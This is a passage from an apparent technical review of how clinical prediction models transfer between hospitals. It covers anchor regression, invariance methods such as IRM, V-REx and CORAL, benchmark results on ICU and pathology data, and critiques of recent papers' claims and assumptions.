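The researchers treated the first six databases as core and tested on each one after training on the other five. They expected the last three to be the most unusual and used them only for testing, with models trained on all six core databases. The anchor was the database, so the 207 hospitals in eICU counted as one environment. The two MIMIC databases come from the same Boston hospital, so testing on either one is not testing at an entirely new hospital.

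Two of the four tasks were to predict whether a patient would develop circulatory failure within 8 hours and whether a patient would develop severe kidney injury within 48 hours. The other two were to predict the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours ahead and the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead. Each model used 100 to 200 features that summarized the patient's recent history.

The databases differ in the usual ways, and some lack variables that others record. The outcomes are not quite comparable either. PICdb and Zigong contain few blood pressure readings, so the researchers had to count some patients with no reading as free of circulatory failure.

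For the main analysis, they extended anchor regression to boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Anchor boosting fits each new tree to r_i + (γ − 1)·r̄_e, where r_i is the patient's residual and r̄_e is the average residual at that patient's database. At γ = 5, if the average residual at a database is 0.5, a patient there whose prediction is exactly right has a target of 2. The new tree therefore tends to raise predictions for patients who resemble those in that database. The algorithm then chooses the tree's output values to minimize the whole penalized error, and adds a tenth of the result to the model. An earlier version without this optimization broke down whenever γ was 50 or more.

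The worst-case theorem does not cover boosted trees, but trees have one practical advantage at an unusual hospital. Their predictions level off outside the range of the training data, while a linear model's keep rising or falling.

### What a one percent gain is worth

For creatinine, anchor boosting with γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1% at eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% at the pediatric database, PICdb. Linear anchor regression reduced the error by 1% to 3% at SICdb, Zigong and PICdb, and by less at eICU and MIMIC-III. For kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve improved by about 1% at some databases and 4% at PICdb. Results for lactate and circulatory failure were mixed, with gains at some databases, often the unusual ones.

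These gains depend on a good choice of γ, which a new hospital cannot identify without data of its own. They are also small. Londschien and colleagues argue that they matter more than the percentages suggest, and convert them into numbers of local patients. The conversion has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of patients from the target database, starting with 25 and then increasing the number.
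2. Train a model on those patients alone.
3. Repeat this 20 times for each sample size and take the median performance.
4. Find the number of patients at which the local model performs as well as the external one.

In an invented example, a local model has an error of 0.200 when trained on 1,000 patients and 0.198 when trained on 2,000. If the anchor penalty reduces the external model's error from 0.200 to 0.198, the gain is only 1%, but a hospital would need 2,000 patients of its own instead of 1,000 to get the same improvement.

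The study found that anchor boosting at MIMIC-III and linear anchor regression at eICU, SICdb and Zigong also roughly doubled the equivalent number of patients. At PICdb, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external models. The 3% gain there was equivalent to relatively few extra patients, because local models improve quickly when they have so little data.

Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest for the most unusual databases. For PICdb, that is true of the percentage gain but not of the gain in equivalent patients. Converting gains to equivalent patients shows how much data collection the penalty could save, which is useful for a hospital deciding whether to build its own model. But the error is still only 1% lower, and the conversion doesn't make predictions more accurate for patients.

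### Choosing the anchor strength

In theory, γ should reflect how much more a new hospital differs from the average than the training hospitals do. Usually nobody knows this in advance, so Londschien and colleagues left out one core database at a time and chose the γ with the lowest average error on the omitted databases, typically between 1 and 4. They consider that range reasonable for another general adult unit but too small for the three unusual databases, because the core databases give no indication of how different a children's hospital is.

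Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ to reduce the larger errors instead of the average error. They tested this on hourly bike rentals, with each day as an anchor level. The best γ was about 0.35 for the 5th percentile of the daily errors and about 2 for the 90th, where it reduced the error by about 10% compared with least squares. This approach suits the intensive care data less well because the databases differ in how hard they are to predict, by far more than the penalty gains. The database with the largest error may simply have less predictable patients.

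The best γ also depends on ordinary regularization, which shrinks a model's coefficients to avoid fitting noise. In the linear models, making this regularization ten times stronger reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten. Because of this dependence, even someone who knew how unusual a new hospital was could not get the right γ directly from the theory. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for the dependence, and they saw no clear pattern of this kind in the boosted trees.

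Each site's penalty is proportional to its size, n_e, so large sites dominate the total. Of the creatinine observations in the six core databases, 72% come from eICU and MIMIC-IV. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise giving every site equal weight when sizes are very uneven.

The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory suggests. Besides the database, Londschien and colleagues tried three alternatives:

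- the database combined with admission type, insurance type, ward and year
- diagnosis codes
- individual patient identifiers

For lactate, each of these anchors could improve linear predictions at SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. The improvement from diagnosis codes is surprising because staff usually assign the codes at the end of a stay, so they can depend on the measurements the model uses. That violates the assumption that nothing in the model influences the anchor. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that the method is robust. It is good news for hospitals without an ideal anchor, but it also suggests that the theorem may not fully explain why the penalty helps.

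### When a hospital has patients of its own

A hospital that has collected some data can do more than adopt an external model. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes, depending on how many local patients are available:

| Local patients | Best approach |
|---|---|
| Very few | Use the external model unchanged |
| An intermediate number | Refit the external model on local patients |
| Many, often 10,000 to 50,000 or more | Train a new model on local patients alone |

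To refit a linear model, the method minimizes the error on local patients plus a penalty for moving the coefficients away from the external ones. For boosted trees, it keeps each tree's splits and updates only the output values. If a group of patients has a value of 0.2 in the external model and 0.4 based on the local data, a weight of 80% on the external value gives 0.24. Cross-validation on local patients determines the weight.

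The point at which refitting starts to help varies by database and task. At five of the six core databases, all except SICdb, a model trained only on local data needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unchanged external model. Refitting still did better than both at that point, and the external data stopped helping only at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a large foundation model, a single model meant for many tasks, on similar data. They got comparable results, in which the external data was about as useful as data from several thousand local patients.

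External data helped less at SICdb and the three unusual databases. For lactate and creatinine at PICdb, external data helped only about as much as data from 100 local patients.

The researchers extrapolated some of the higher thresholds by extending the performance curves beyond the number of patients available. The Amsterdam database, for instance, has creatinine data for only 8,946 patients, so any threshold above that is an estimate. The comparison also uses patients with known outcomes, and a hospital may have to wait months or years to collect those outcomes.

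Refitting uses γ = 1, so it no longer penalizes site differences. If the external model underestimates the benefit of a hospital's protocol, refitting on local outcomes can correct the estimate. But the model can also learn the local laboratory's practices, which does no harm until those practices change.

### A better protocol or a miscalibrated analyzer?

The anchor penalty depends only on the size of a hospital's average residual, not on its cause. In an invented example, hospitals A and B have the same number of patients and record a severity score X and a later organ-failure score Y. Y equals X plus noise at A and X − 1 plus noise at B. X has variance 1 within each hospital and averages 0 at A and 1 at B.

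B may have sicker patients and a protocol that lowers every organ-failure score by one point. Or the hospitals may have equally sick patients and the same care, and B's blood analyzer may add one point to every severity score. The records are the same in both cases, so anchor regression gives the same results:

| Anchor strength γ | Coefficient on severity | Average residual at A | Average residual at B |
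|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty reduces the average residuals by giving severity less weight, even though one more point of severity goes with one more point of organ failure at both hospitals. At a very large γ, every patient gets the same prediction, as happened with ICP when the effects of sicker patients and better intensive care canceled out. A moderate γ at least keeps part of the relation between severity and organ failure.

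Suppose Hospital C uses B's protocol and A's analyzer, and its patients have an average severity score of 0.5. All four models predict an average organ-failure score of 0. The actual average is −0.5 if the protocol works and +0.5 if only the analyzer differed, and no choice of γ can correct this error.

The penalty sometimes has no effect. If severity averaged 0 at both hospitals, the coefficient would be 1 at every γ and the average residuals would stay at +0.5 and −0.5. A linear model can reduce a hospital's average residual only by using features whose averages differ between hospitals.

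The penalty can therefore favor an artifact. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, a model that recognized the hospital from its metal tokens could match the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the low one at NIH, so its residuals would average zero at each hospital. A model that used only signs of disease would probably predict too few cases at Mount Sinai and too many at NIH, so anchor regression would penalize it. IRM, by contrast, is designed to discard the tokens.

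Comparing results at different values of γ can reveal a problem but not its cause. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that coefficients are causal effects if they are the same at γ = 0 and at a very large γ, provided that the linear model holds, the anchor directly shifts every feature and no effects cancel out. In the example, the coefficient on severity falls from 1 to 0 whether B has a better protocol or a faulty analyzer.

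Knowing the cause would still help in choosing γ. A large γ protects against a new hospital where severity scores are much higher but outcomes are no worse. If the analyzer explains the difference between A and B, such a hospital is easy to imagine, because another analyzer could be off by three points. If the protocol explains it, such a hospital is harder to imagine, because it would need both patients who are three points sicker and a protocol that is three times as effective.

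The modeler can also choose a more specific anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend one that records the kind of difference the model should withstand. If the analyzer that processed each sample is known, using it as the anchor directs the penalty at differences between machines. This leaves protocol effects alone only if each analyzer serves patients under the same mix of protocols.

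## Do invariance methods help at hospitals the model has not seen?

Invariance methods aim to keep a model accurate at a new hospital, so their value depends on how much accuracy an ordinary model loses there. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) measured that loss on 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, taken from eICU, the US intensive care database. They used logistic regression to predict whether a patient would die in hospital from 14 features of the first 24 hours: age, whether the admission was for elective surgery, and 12 physiological measurements.

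Most of the hospitals were too small for a model of their own, so the researchers tested transfer between single hospitals only among the ten largest. They drew 1,631 stays from each of these, trained a model on 90% of them and tested it at the other hospitals. They also pooled the hospitals into four US regions and tested models trained in one region on data from the others. They repeated everything on 100 random samples. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets.

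| | Between single hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays drawn per site | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| AUC at the test site | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change in AUC from the training site | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope at the test site | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Gap between racial groups in the share of deaths missed | 0.093 (0.046 to 0.168) | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.074) |

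A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The last row compares African American, Hispanic and Asian patients with everyone else. AUC and calibration did not show where this gap was large, so a model can do well on both at a new hospital and still miss many more deaths in one group.

When models trained at one hospital were tested at another, the AUC typically fell only slightly, and in a quarter of cases it rose by 0.032 or more. But for models trained at the largest hospital, which had an unusually low death rate, the AUC fell by a median of 0.087.

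Moving models between regions was much safer than moving them between single hospitals, which suggests that pooling hospitals helps. However, the regional models were also trained on three times as many patients. Each single-hospital model was trained on about 1,470 stays, which would include only about 60 to 140 deaths at typical death rates of 3.9% to 9.3%. Overfitting a small sample also produces calibration slopes below 1, so some of the poor calibration may come from sample size rather than differences between hospitals.

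The distribution of the data nonetheless differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. Singh and colleagues then learned a partial causal graph, much like the one in I-SPEC, to see which variables the hospital influenced directly. These were age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements, including temperature and urine output. The hospital affected the other features only through these. A hospital's region, size and teaching status explained some, but not all, of the variation.

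The size of the overall shift between two hospitals barely predicted how much a model's performance would drop. The graph also does not show why temperature or urine output differed. Singh and colleagues say that care practices or spurious correlations could be responsible, and that the database lacks relevant facts such as patient load and budgets. All the hospitals belonged to one remote intensive care program, so the losses could be larger elsewhere.

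### Seven methods against ordinary training

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether specialized methods reduce such losses. It compared ERM with seven methods, including IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO and CORAL. GroupDRO minimizes the highest error among the training sites, and CORAL makes the averages and correlations of a network's internal features match across sites.

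For one task, networks predicted in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of data on 30,680 eICU patients. The researchers trained on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South. For the other tasks, they trained on two chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and tested on PadChest, the only one of their four collections from outside the United States. They also trained an ERM model on the test site's own data for comparison.

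| AUC at the test site | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | CORAL | Trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.841 |

No method beat ERM consistently. CORAL had the largest gain, 0.038 on pneumonia, but ERM's result on that task had a standard deviation of 0.053 across five runs. CORAL did slightly worse than ERM on the other two tasks. The intensive care task was a poor test because ERM's performance did not drop at hospitals in the South. Strengthening the invariance penalties on that task lowered performance.

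The X-ray models did lose performance at unseen hospitals, so invariance methods had room to help, but there were only two training environments. By Rosenfeld and colleagues' count for linear representations, two environments can rule out only one spurious dimension. The results are therefore good evidence of how these methods perform with two X-ray collections, but weaker evidence of how they could perform with twenty.

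### Shifts that the researchers built in

Zhang and colleagues also added spurious features to the eICU data. In one experiment, the added feature was a copy of the outcome with some values wrong. In the most misleading version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions but for 90% in the South. A model that relied on the copy would predict death for most of the patients in the South who survived.

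The researchers chose each method's settings, such as the penalty weight, once using held-out patients from the training regions and once using patients from hospitals with no recorded region. For the second group, they made the copy wrong half the time, so it carried no information.

| Errors in the copy, training regions | Patients used to choose settings | ERM | IRM | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
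| 0%, 10%, 20% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
| 0%, 10%, 20% | Separate hospitals | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | Separate hospitals | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | Separate hospitals | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.868 |

The methods helped most when the copy was a strong clue in training. ERM then relied on it so heavily that it did worse than guessing in the South, which left much room for improvement. When the copy was uninformative on average, ERM already ignored it, and the methods added almost nothing. The best AUC with a strong clue was 0.733, still far below the roughly 0.87 that ERM reached without the copy.

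In the top two rows, the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. Choosing settings on the separate hospitals raised ERM's AUC by 0.37, while the best method added less than 0.1 to ERM under either procedure. For this reason, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the widely used DomainBed image tests, recommends that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings. A real developer would rarely have a validation hospital that falls so neatly between the training hospitals and the new one.

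In another experiment, the researchers altered patients' admission weights so that weight predicted death, and reversed the relation in the South. Doubling the differences between the training regions raised AUC by about the same amount for ordinary training (ERM), from 0.388 to 0.556, as for IRM, from 0.386 to 0.557.

The third kind of shift imitated biased selection. The researchers removed patients from the data so that 60% to 80% of the remaining men and 5% to 15% of the remaining women in each training region had died, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. ERM scored 0.766 and the best method scored 0.782. When the researchers added each patient's gender as an input, these scores fell to 0.652 and 0.657.

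Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons why the methods did better with these shifts than with real X-rays. An artificial shift usually involves one feature with a very strong effect, so a penalty can detect it and a model can drop it without losing much else. Real differences between hospitals are subtler and involve many features at once. The real training sites may also have been too few or too similar, and IRM is known to fail even in simple examples. The study did not test these explanations.

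### Why the local model nearly always won

The model trained on the test site's own data beat ERM and all seven specialized methods in every X-ray test and under every artificial shift. It did so partly by learning relations that hold for local patients, scanners and labels, and partly by learning the artificial ones. In the South, where the copied outcome was wrong for 90% of patients, the local model reached an AUC of 0.963 because it had learned to predict the opposite of the copy. That rule would have performed very badly in any of the training regions.

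If the local model does better, the outside model did not capture something useful at that site, which could be an effect of treatment, a difference in patients or a quirk of the records.

The exception was the original eICU data, where the local model scored 0.852 and ERM 0.879. The other regions supplied 18,007 patients, while the whole southern group had 10,827. The relations were apparently much the same everywhere, so the larger sample helped more than local data did.

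### Four intensive care databases

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, found larger losses in intensive care. Their networks predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, using data on 334,812 stays from Amsterdam, Switzerland (HiRID), Boston (MIMIC-IV) and the many US hospitals in eICU. When they trained on one database and tested on another, the AUC sometimes fell by about 0.2.

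Training on three databases together and testing on the fourth reduced the loss. The pooled model usually did about as well as the best model from any single database, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which database will suit a new hospital. The researchers then compared ERM with five other methods, including V-REx, CORAL and GroupDRO. The gains were erratic, as the results for kidney injury show.

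| Test database | ERM | V-REx | CORAL | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| HiRID | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.713 | 0.686 |
| eICU | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.723 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.833 |

V-REx had the largest gain in the study, 0.071 at HiRID, but lost between 0.054 and 0.148 at the other three databases. This may be partly because patient mix differed between hospitals, which V-REx handles badly. The rate of kidney injury, for example, ranged from 18.6% in Amsterdam to 41.7% in Boston. GroupDRO was the safest alternative, as it was never significantly worse than ERM and was significantly better in 2 of 12 tests.

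Even those two wins are weak evidence. The researchers made 60 comparisons with ERM and counted a difference as significant at p < 0.1, so about three wins would appear by chance if no method helped. Londschien and colleagues later tested anchor regression on data that included these four databases, and they also found small gains that varied by database.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that using eICU may have hidden the problem in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. The database includes so many hospitals that almost every test hospital probably resembles some training hospital. Four databases may instead be too few for a method to learn which relations change. Specialized methods may help most at some number of hospitals in between, but the study could not test this.

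### Tumor tissue from five hospitals

Invariance methods seem better suited to the pathology dataset Camelyon17, where the task is to detect whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests built from real differences between data sources, includes a version with patches from five hospitals. The images probably vary between hospitals mainly because laboratories stain the tissue differently, and these staining differences are artifacts.

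*WILDS* trained models on three hospitals, chose settings on a fourth and tested on a fifth. ERM correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals but only 70.3% of those from the fifth. Half of the patches contained tumor, so guessing would score 50%. The three alternatives scored lower than ERM at the fifth hospital: GroupDRO reached 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%.

The ranking of the methods is uncertain because results varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points. The tissue sample was also small. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the 302,436 training patches came from 30 slides, ten per hospital, and the 85,054 test patches came from only ten slides. Patches from one slide share the same patient and stain, so they are far from independent.

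In more recent work, models trained with ordinary ERM still do much worse at hospitals they have not seen. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run of the ERM recipe with 96.6% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study from the same year in which a better-tuned version of ERM nonetheless outperformed all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed, a set of general image tests.

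One 2026 study offers a new way to measure how readily a network uses signs of which hospital the data came from, and another from the same year claims to have removed those signs.

### Adding one type of cancer from a new center

In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer in tissue images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from many medical centers. They trained each network twice, first without any images from one center, then with that center's images of only one cancer type added. Both times, they tested the network on the same images from that center, with equal numbers of each type.

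A network that had learned what the cancers look like should not get worse when given more examples of them. The table gives the results for EfficientNet, a network the researchers trained on images from three other centers and tested on images from Johns Hopkins.

| Errors on Johns Hopkins images | No Johns Hopkins images in training | One cancer type added |
|---|---|---|
| The type that was added | 50% | 7% |
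| The type that was left out | 14% | 71% |
| Average | 32% | 39% |

The network apparently learned that tissue that looks like it came from Johns Hopkins has the added type of cancer. Kheiri and colleagues summarize the effect by subtracting the change in error for the added type from the change for the other type. Here that gives (0.71 − 0.14) − (0.07 − 0.50) = 1.00, on a scale from −2 to 2. The score was positive for all three networks they tried, at every center, regardless of which type they added.

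Some of the paper's reported numbers are inconsistent. The highest score is listed as 1.15, for a network called ResNet, but the error rates printed beside it give 0.37. The worked example also matches the results table only if the names of the two cancers are swapped.

The score also counts some legitimate learning as reliance on the center. A network might make fewer errors on the added type because it has learned how that cancer looks with the center's stain. If errors on the other type had stayed at 14%, the score at Johns Hopkins would still have been 0.43. The rise in those errors from 14% to 71% is clearer evidence of a shortcut.

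The researchers created that shortcut by training on Johns Hopkins images that all had the same diagnosis. The test therefore shows how readily a network uses information about the center when the center perfectly predicts the diagnosis. A network trained on both diagnoses from every center might use that information much less. The test also doesn't identify which image features the network used to distinguish the centers. Kheiri and colleagues suspect staining, slide preparation and scanners, but differences between the centers' patients could also contribute.

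### A method that treats the hospital as an instrument

Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, report larger gains. Their method uses the hospital as an instrument, as in the earlier example about fluid and swelling, but only among patients in the same demographic group. The reason for the groups is that age and other characteristics influence which hospital a patient attends. If Y is the diagnosis and p is the model's predicted probability, the method penalizes violations of

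E[Y − p | hospital, demographics] = E[Y − p | demographics]

Within each demographic group, predictions should not be too high at one hospital and too low at another. A second network looks for patterns in the errors that depend on the hospital, and the main network learns to reduce those patterns. The penalty resembles the one in anchor regression but is applied separately to each group.

The researchers tested the method on Camelyon17 and on three chest X-ray collections, leaving out one collection at a time. They altered Camelyon17 to link an artificial grouping variable to the hospital, so their Camelyon17 scores are not comparable with those from *WILDS*.

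| | Accuracy, Camelyon17 | Accuracy in the worst group, Camelyon17 | AUC, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 55.2% | 0.801 |
| Hospital as instrument, no demographic groups | 91.3% | 63.5% | 0.814 |
| CIV-DG with "Random Z" | 92.1% | 66.9% | 0.825 |
| CIV-DG | 93.2% | 70.5% | 0.842 |

Bai and colleagues take their method's advantage over a randomized version as evidence that causal information produced the gains. But the randomized version achieved about three quarters of the full method's improvement in accuracy over ERM on Camelyon17, and more than half on X-rays. They give few details of the randomization. If it broke the link between images and hospitals, most of the gain must come from something else, such as the extra regularization.

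The assumptions are also hard to accept for the X-rays. The method assumes that the hospital does not affect the diagnostic label and that, among patients with the same demographics, the choice of hospital is unrelated to unrecorded severity. Together, these imply that patients of the same age and sex have the same rate of each diagnosis at every hospital. But in the data that Zhang and colleagues prepared from the same three collections, 7.4% of images were labeled as pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR, 2.5% in CheXpert and 1.3% in the NIH collection. Under the assumptions, differences in age and sex would have to explain this nearly sixfold gap. Looser labeling or sicker patients, like those Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai, are more likely explanations, and either would violate the assumptions.

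Even if the assumptions hold, the penalty may not remove artifacts. As with anchor regression, a model can use scanner marks to identify the hospital and still have an average error of zero in every group at every hospital, so the penalty does not discourage using those marks.

### What a feature plot can show

Bai and colleagues also present a t-SNE plot as proof that their method, CIV-DG, removes artifacts. The plot reduces a network's many internal features to two dimensions while trying to keep similar images close together. With the baseline model, images from different hospitals formed separate clusters. With CIV-DG, images from different hospitals mixed and formed two clusters, one with tumor and one without.

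This is reasonable evidence that the features carried less information about the hospital, but they may still have carried some, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the full set of features. Training a classifier to identify the hospital from those features would be a stricter check.

The plot gives even less evidence about what kind of information the network discarded. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and stains, but 80% of patients at one and 20% at the other have advanced disease. A network that discards every sign of how advanced the disease is will mix the two hospitals' features perfectly, although there was no artifact to remove. A plot of those features could look just like the one for CIV-DG.

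For Camelyon17, much of the lost information was plausibly about staining, but the evidence for this comes from earlier research on how tissue images vary, not from the plot. Researchers could test this by dividing tissue from the same patients among several laboratories, a version of the traveling-subject design. Any features that then differed between laboratories would reflect preparation and imaging, and a method that removed only those features would have done what Bai and colleagues claim.

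### What a held-out hospital can show

Testing a model at a hospital that supplied no training data measures how well the model works there. It is much harder to learn from this result why the model did well or badly.

Some hospitals' patients are harder to predict than others', so *WILDS* recommends comparing models on the same test site, with and without training data from that site. The drop in accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% on Camelyon17 is between different hospitals, so on its own it could partly reflect more difficult tissue. In an additional comparison, moving one slide from the test hospital into the training data raised accuracy on that hospital's other slides, so more difficult tissue can't explain the whole drop.

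The same comparison can reveal a problem even when performance looks stable. In the study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUC of 0.749 there and 0.769 at MIMIC-IV, so it seemed to transfer perfectly. But a model trained at MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 there. Sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV patients, which hid the eICU model's shortfall of 0.055.

Even with a local model, we can't tell what caused a drop in accuracy. In the invented example below, a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% at a new hospital for one of three reasons.

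| Reason for the drop | Outside model at the new hospital | Local model at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are harder to predict | 80% | 80% |
| A scanner mark that the model relied on is missing | 80% | 90% |
| A treatment protocol changes who survives | 80% | 90% |

The local model separates the first reason from the other two, but it gives identical results for the scanner and the protocol. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that accuracy can also fall because images have an unfamiliar style, even if the model never used a spurious feature. For example, a network may rely on the right signs of a tumor but fail to detect them in a different stain.

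The choice of measure also matters. If a hospital's protocol halves every patient's odds of death, the AUC of a model trained elsewhere may hardly change, even though every predicted risk is too high. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that their pooled models often overestimated risk in the new database, even where the AUC was good. They could not determine how much of the variation in outcome rates came from differences between patients and how much from differences in the records.

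Testing at a single held-out hospital also doesn't show how much the loss varies between hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* held out two, and the same model lost 18 percentage points at one and 29 at the other.

A model may be accurate at a new hospital only because that hospital shares the practices of those that supplied the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that ERM could do well across large US hospitals while relying on spurious relations that all of them share. The asthma model of Caruana and colleagues would pass a test at any hospital that also rushed asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care. Exposing its error would require a hospital that treats those patients differently, and the testers would have to know enough about its care to choose it for that reason.

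## When is site-specific information worth using?

A prediction can be equally reliable at every hospital and still not be very informative. In the earlier pneumonia example, which was an extreme case, the only invariant prediction gave every patient a 7% risk of death. In a milder and probably more common case, the invariant features help predict the outcome, but the features that vary between hospitals are more predictive.

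In an invented example, half the patients at hospitals A and B deteriorate. A bedside sign predicts the outcome correctly for 75% of patients at both. Staff at A tick a checkbox on the chart for patients who worry them, and it matches the outcome for 90% of patients. Staff at B tick the same box for patients who are nearly ready to go home, so it matches the outcome for 10%. Among patients with the same outcome, errors in the sign and the box are unrelated.

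| Rule | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the box | 90% | 10% |
| Do the opposite of the box | 10% | 90% |

The box is a spurious feature, and the difference in how staff use it is an artifact. An invariance method should drop the box and keep the sign. This protects the model at a hospital where staff habits are unknown, but it lowers accuracy by 15 points at each of A and B, where anyone who knows the local habit can use the box.

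### Unstable inputs with a safeguard

Diaz, Golland and colleagues make this argument formally in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026). They divide a model's inputs into stable ones, X_s, and unstable ones, X_u, and make four assumptions:

- Given X_s, the outcome Y does not depend on the environment.
- Given X_u, it does.
- In every environment, X_u adds information about Y beyond what X_s provides.
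- X_s carries some information about Y.

Let H(Y | X_s) be the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the stable inputs are known. By the first assumption, it is the same everywhere. In environment e, the uncertainty that remains with both kinds of input is

H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) = H(Y | X_s) − I_e(Y; X_u | X_s)

The last term is the information that the unstable inputs add, which is positive under the third assumption. So the best predictor that uses both stable and unstable inputs always beats the best one that uses only stable inputs. In the checkbox example, the remaining uncertainty at either hospital is 0.81 bits with the sign alone and 0.40 bits with both the sign and the checkbox.

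However, this result compares the best predictors for each environment separately. At B, the better predictor reverses the meaning of the box, which nobody could learn from A's records. The result shows how much worse a model does when it ignores unstable inputs, but not that a model trained elsewhere would do better by using them.

Diaz and colleagues propose MaskGen, a method for segmentation, which means outlining an organ or other structure in a scan. The model receives the raw image, which is the unstable input, and a stable set of features from a separate network, trained beforehand on synthetic images so that its output changes little between scanners. The model tends to rely on the raw image because that works well on the training data. MaskGen therefore hides a random selection of the inputs at each training step, so the model must sometimes work without the raw image.

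The researchers prove that, under some further conditions on the training process, the finished model must make some use of the stable features. They conclude that these features guarantee a minimum level of performance, but the proof doesn't establish this. Suppose a flexible model trains at A while the sign and the box are hidden at random. It can learn to predict from the box when the box is visible and from the sign when the box is hidden. At B the box is always visible, so the model always predicts from it and is right for 10% of patients.

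The case for MaskGen therefore rests on its experiments. These used six datasets and the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap (100 is a perfect match). MaskGen had the best average rank among ten methods. When the shift was from one type of brain-vessel scan to another, it scored 47.8, compared with 24.6 for ERM. Only the prostate MRI dataset tested a change of clinical site, and MaskGen scored 84.7 there, compared with 83.0 for ERM. With only five training patients, the gap on prostate scans was much larger, with MaskGen at 64.2 and ERM at 27.8.

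The value of adding the raw image also depended on the stable features. The table shows validation scores for prostate scans when each of two networks supplied those features.

| Network supplying the stable features | Stable features only | With the image, nothing hidden | With the image, half the inputs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| anatomix | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| nnInteractive | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.1 |

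With the second network, the stable features alone did nearly as well as the combination. Segmentation is also a favorable task for this approach, because a hospital's treatment policy doesn't change the correct outline of the prostate. The experiment therefore involves artifacts and patient mix, but no policy effects on the outcome.

### Shared and domain-specific features

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, instead learn both kinds of feature from the same images. One part of their network learns features that don't reveal which training domain an image came from, while another learns features that do. A penalty keeps the two sets uncorrelated, and a classifier uses both. To prepare the domain-specific features for a new domain, the method repeatedly sets aside one training domain, updates the model on the others and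 adjusts it to do well on the one set aside.

Their theorem concerns two training domains with inputs X¹ and X². If Z is the best representation of what the two domains share, then

I(X¹; Y) = I(Z; Y) + ε₁

where I measures information about the label Y, and ε₁ is the information about Y in the first domain's inputs that the second domain's inputs lack. If ε₁ is positive, a model that uses only shared features loses information in the first domain. Like the result on stable inputs, the theorem says nothing about an unseen domain.

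Bui and colleagues acknowledge that domain-specific features hurt accuracy when a feature goes with a different label in the new domain than it did in training. In their experiments with handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, giving the digit 1 the yellow background that had belonged to the digit 2 reduced accuracy on the digit 1 by 40%. They think such reversals are unlikely in the real world, since camels, for example, will remain more common in deserts than in fields. This assumption is less reasonable for hospitals, where local staff can decide what a form or a testing routine means.

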